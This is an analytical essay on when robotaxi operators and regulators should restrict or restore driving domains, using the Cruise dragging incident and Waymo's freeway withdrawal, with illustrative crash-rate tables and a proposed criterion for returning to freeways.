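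Halving a fleet roughly halves the expected number of crashes, but it doesn't remove any condition from the domain. On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact but terrible when a person is under the car. A smaller fleet made this less likely on any given night, but only a change to the car's response after a collision could have prevented the dragging.

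Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A review Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that staff had intended to show all of it but connection problems probably interfered, and that staff had not pointed out the dragging.

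On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operation in every city two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. During 2024 it returned to a few cities with human drivers. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The California State Assembly still lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both permits.

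### Lost capability and lost trust

The domain can be cut back because of doubt about the cars or doubt about the company. If the cars can't handle closed freeway lanes, it makes sense to exclude freeways and leave the rest of the service alone, because the evidence about city streets is as good as before. If the company has hidden part of what happened in a crash, every claim that depends on its word becomes doubtful, including claims about streets where nothing has gone wrong. A regulator then has good reason to suspend the whole permit.

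A software fault and an incomplete crash report also need different remedies. Cruise's recall may well have fixed the dragging fault, but it could not assure a regulator that the company's next crash report would be complete. For that, the regulator would need raw video and vehicle logs, an outside auditor, or different managers at Cruise. Cruise replaced its chief executive and many of its senior staff, but it was still trying to rebuild its service when its funding ended.

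Waymo's case is mainly about capability. The company told TechCrunch that it had voluntarily restricted its freeway driving in May and notified state and federal regulators, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. California restricted one road type and left Waymo's city service open, which suggests that the DMV still accepts the company's evidence about other roads.

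But an honest company can still misjudge its own repairs. Waymo decided in June that its cars were ready for freeways, and by November they had entered closed lanes at least eleven more times. The DMV could trust Waymo's reports and still want to see the test results itself before the cars next return to freeways.

### The cost of staying off the freeway

Passengers still need to travel after an operator cuts back the domain. Some accept a slower robotaxi trip on surface streets, and others drive themselves or hail a human driver. Either choice could be more dangerous than the trip it replaces.

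Suppose a million robotaxi trips each cover 10 miles by freeway, or 12 miles if they avoid the freeway. The surface-street rate in the table is close to Waymo's published rate, and the other rates are invented.

| How people travel | Injury crashes per million miles | Miles per trip | Injury crashes per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi on the freeway | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| Robotaxi on surface streets | 0.7 | 12 | 8.4 |
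| Human driver on the freeway | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |

If half the passengers choose each alternative, the withdrawal leads to 9.2 injury crashes instead of 3. Suppose that a robotaxi on the freeway enters a closed lane 20 times per million trips, and that the 3 crashes do not include any harm this causes. The withdrawal reduces injury crashes only if more than about 31% of those entries hurt somebody, and none of the entries in the autumn events did.

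That calculation favours staying on the freeway, but it treats all injuries alike. A car that hits a road worker at 60 mph will probably kill them, while many injuries on surface streets are minor. The workers also gain nothing from the taxi and rely on the cones for protection. Under a rule that no group may end up worse off, Waymo's withdrawal was right even if total injuries rose. The robotaxi's freeway crash rate is the least certain figure in the table, since Waymo hasn't published it.

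An operator also loses evidence when it withdraws, because its specialists can continue testing but cover far fewer miles than a public fleet. And if every report of a minor failure leads to a statewide ban, companies have a reason to define failures narrowly. Regulators can reduce this incentive by limiting restrictions on companies that report promptly and by punishing concealment much more harshly than the failure.

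### What a criterion for return should contain

An operator should write the criterion before it sees the results of the new software, when it has less reason to choose a threshold that the software happens to pass. For closed freeway lanes, it might look like this, with invented numbers based on a fleet that passes 1,000 closures a day:

| Part | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Any freeway lane or ramp closed by signs, cones, vehicles or police |
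| Known failures | The new software stays out in replays of every recorded event, and in variations of each |
| Road evidence | No entries in 11,000 supervised passes, spread over many layouts, cities and hours, with every vehicle model |
| If a car still enters | It slows and alerts staff, who keep other cars off that stretch within minutes |
| Return | One city by day, then at night, then the other cities |
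| Reversal | Three entries in 30 days suspend freeway driving everywhere |
| Review | The regulator receives the results before the return, and the operator publishes a summary |

The condition for restoring a domain should cover more than the failure that led to the cutback. Waymo's June recall concerned construction zones, and its November recall concerned closed lanes in general. A criterion limited to construction would have let the cars return without anyone checking how they behaved at a police line.

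The hardest requirement to set is the amount of road evidence. Eleven thousand clean passes would take the 50 test cars about 22 nights and show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below roughly one in 3,600. That only matches the autumn rate in the earlier example. Showing a rate ten times lower would take more than seven months, which is too long to keep useful cars off the road for a fault that has hurt nobody. The remaining evidence has to come from simulation and closed-course tests with many arrangements of cones, and a gradual return to service is needed to check those results.

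The acceptable rate also depends on the size of the fleet. Maxwell cites a Reuters report that Waymo plans to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. If freeway driving grew in proportion and the cars handled closures no better than in the autumn, the fleet as a whole would enter closed lanes more than once a day.

Restoring daytime freeway service first makes sense because road crews do much of their freeway work at night. The operator could restore many of the useful trips early while it gathers evidence about the harder nighttime hours.

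The reversal rule needs a threshold that a good system will rarely reach, such as three entries into closures in 30 days. If the cars enter one in 36,000 closures, the fleet has about a 5% chance of reaching that threshold. If they enter one in 3,600, the chance is about 99%, and the third entry comes after about 11 days on average. Under this rule, Waymo would probably have taken its cars off freeways by mid-October, several weeks before they entered the closure on Highway 101.
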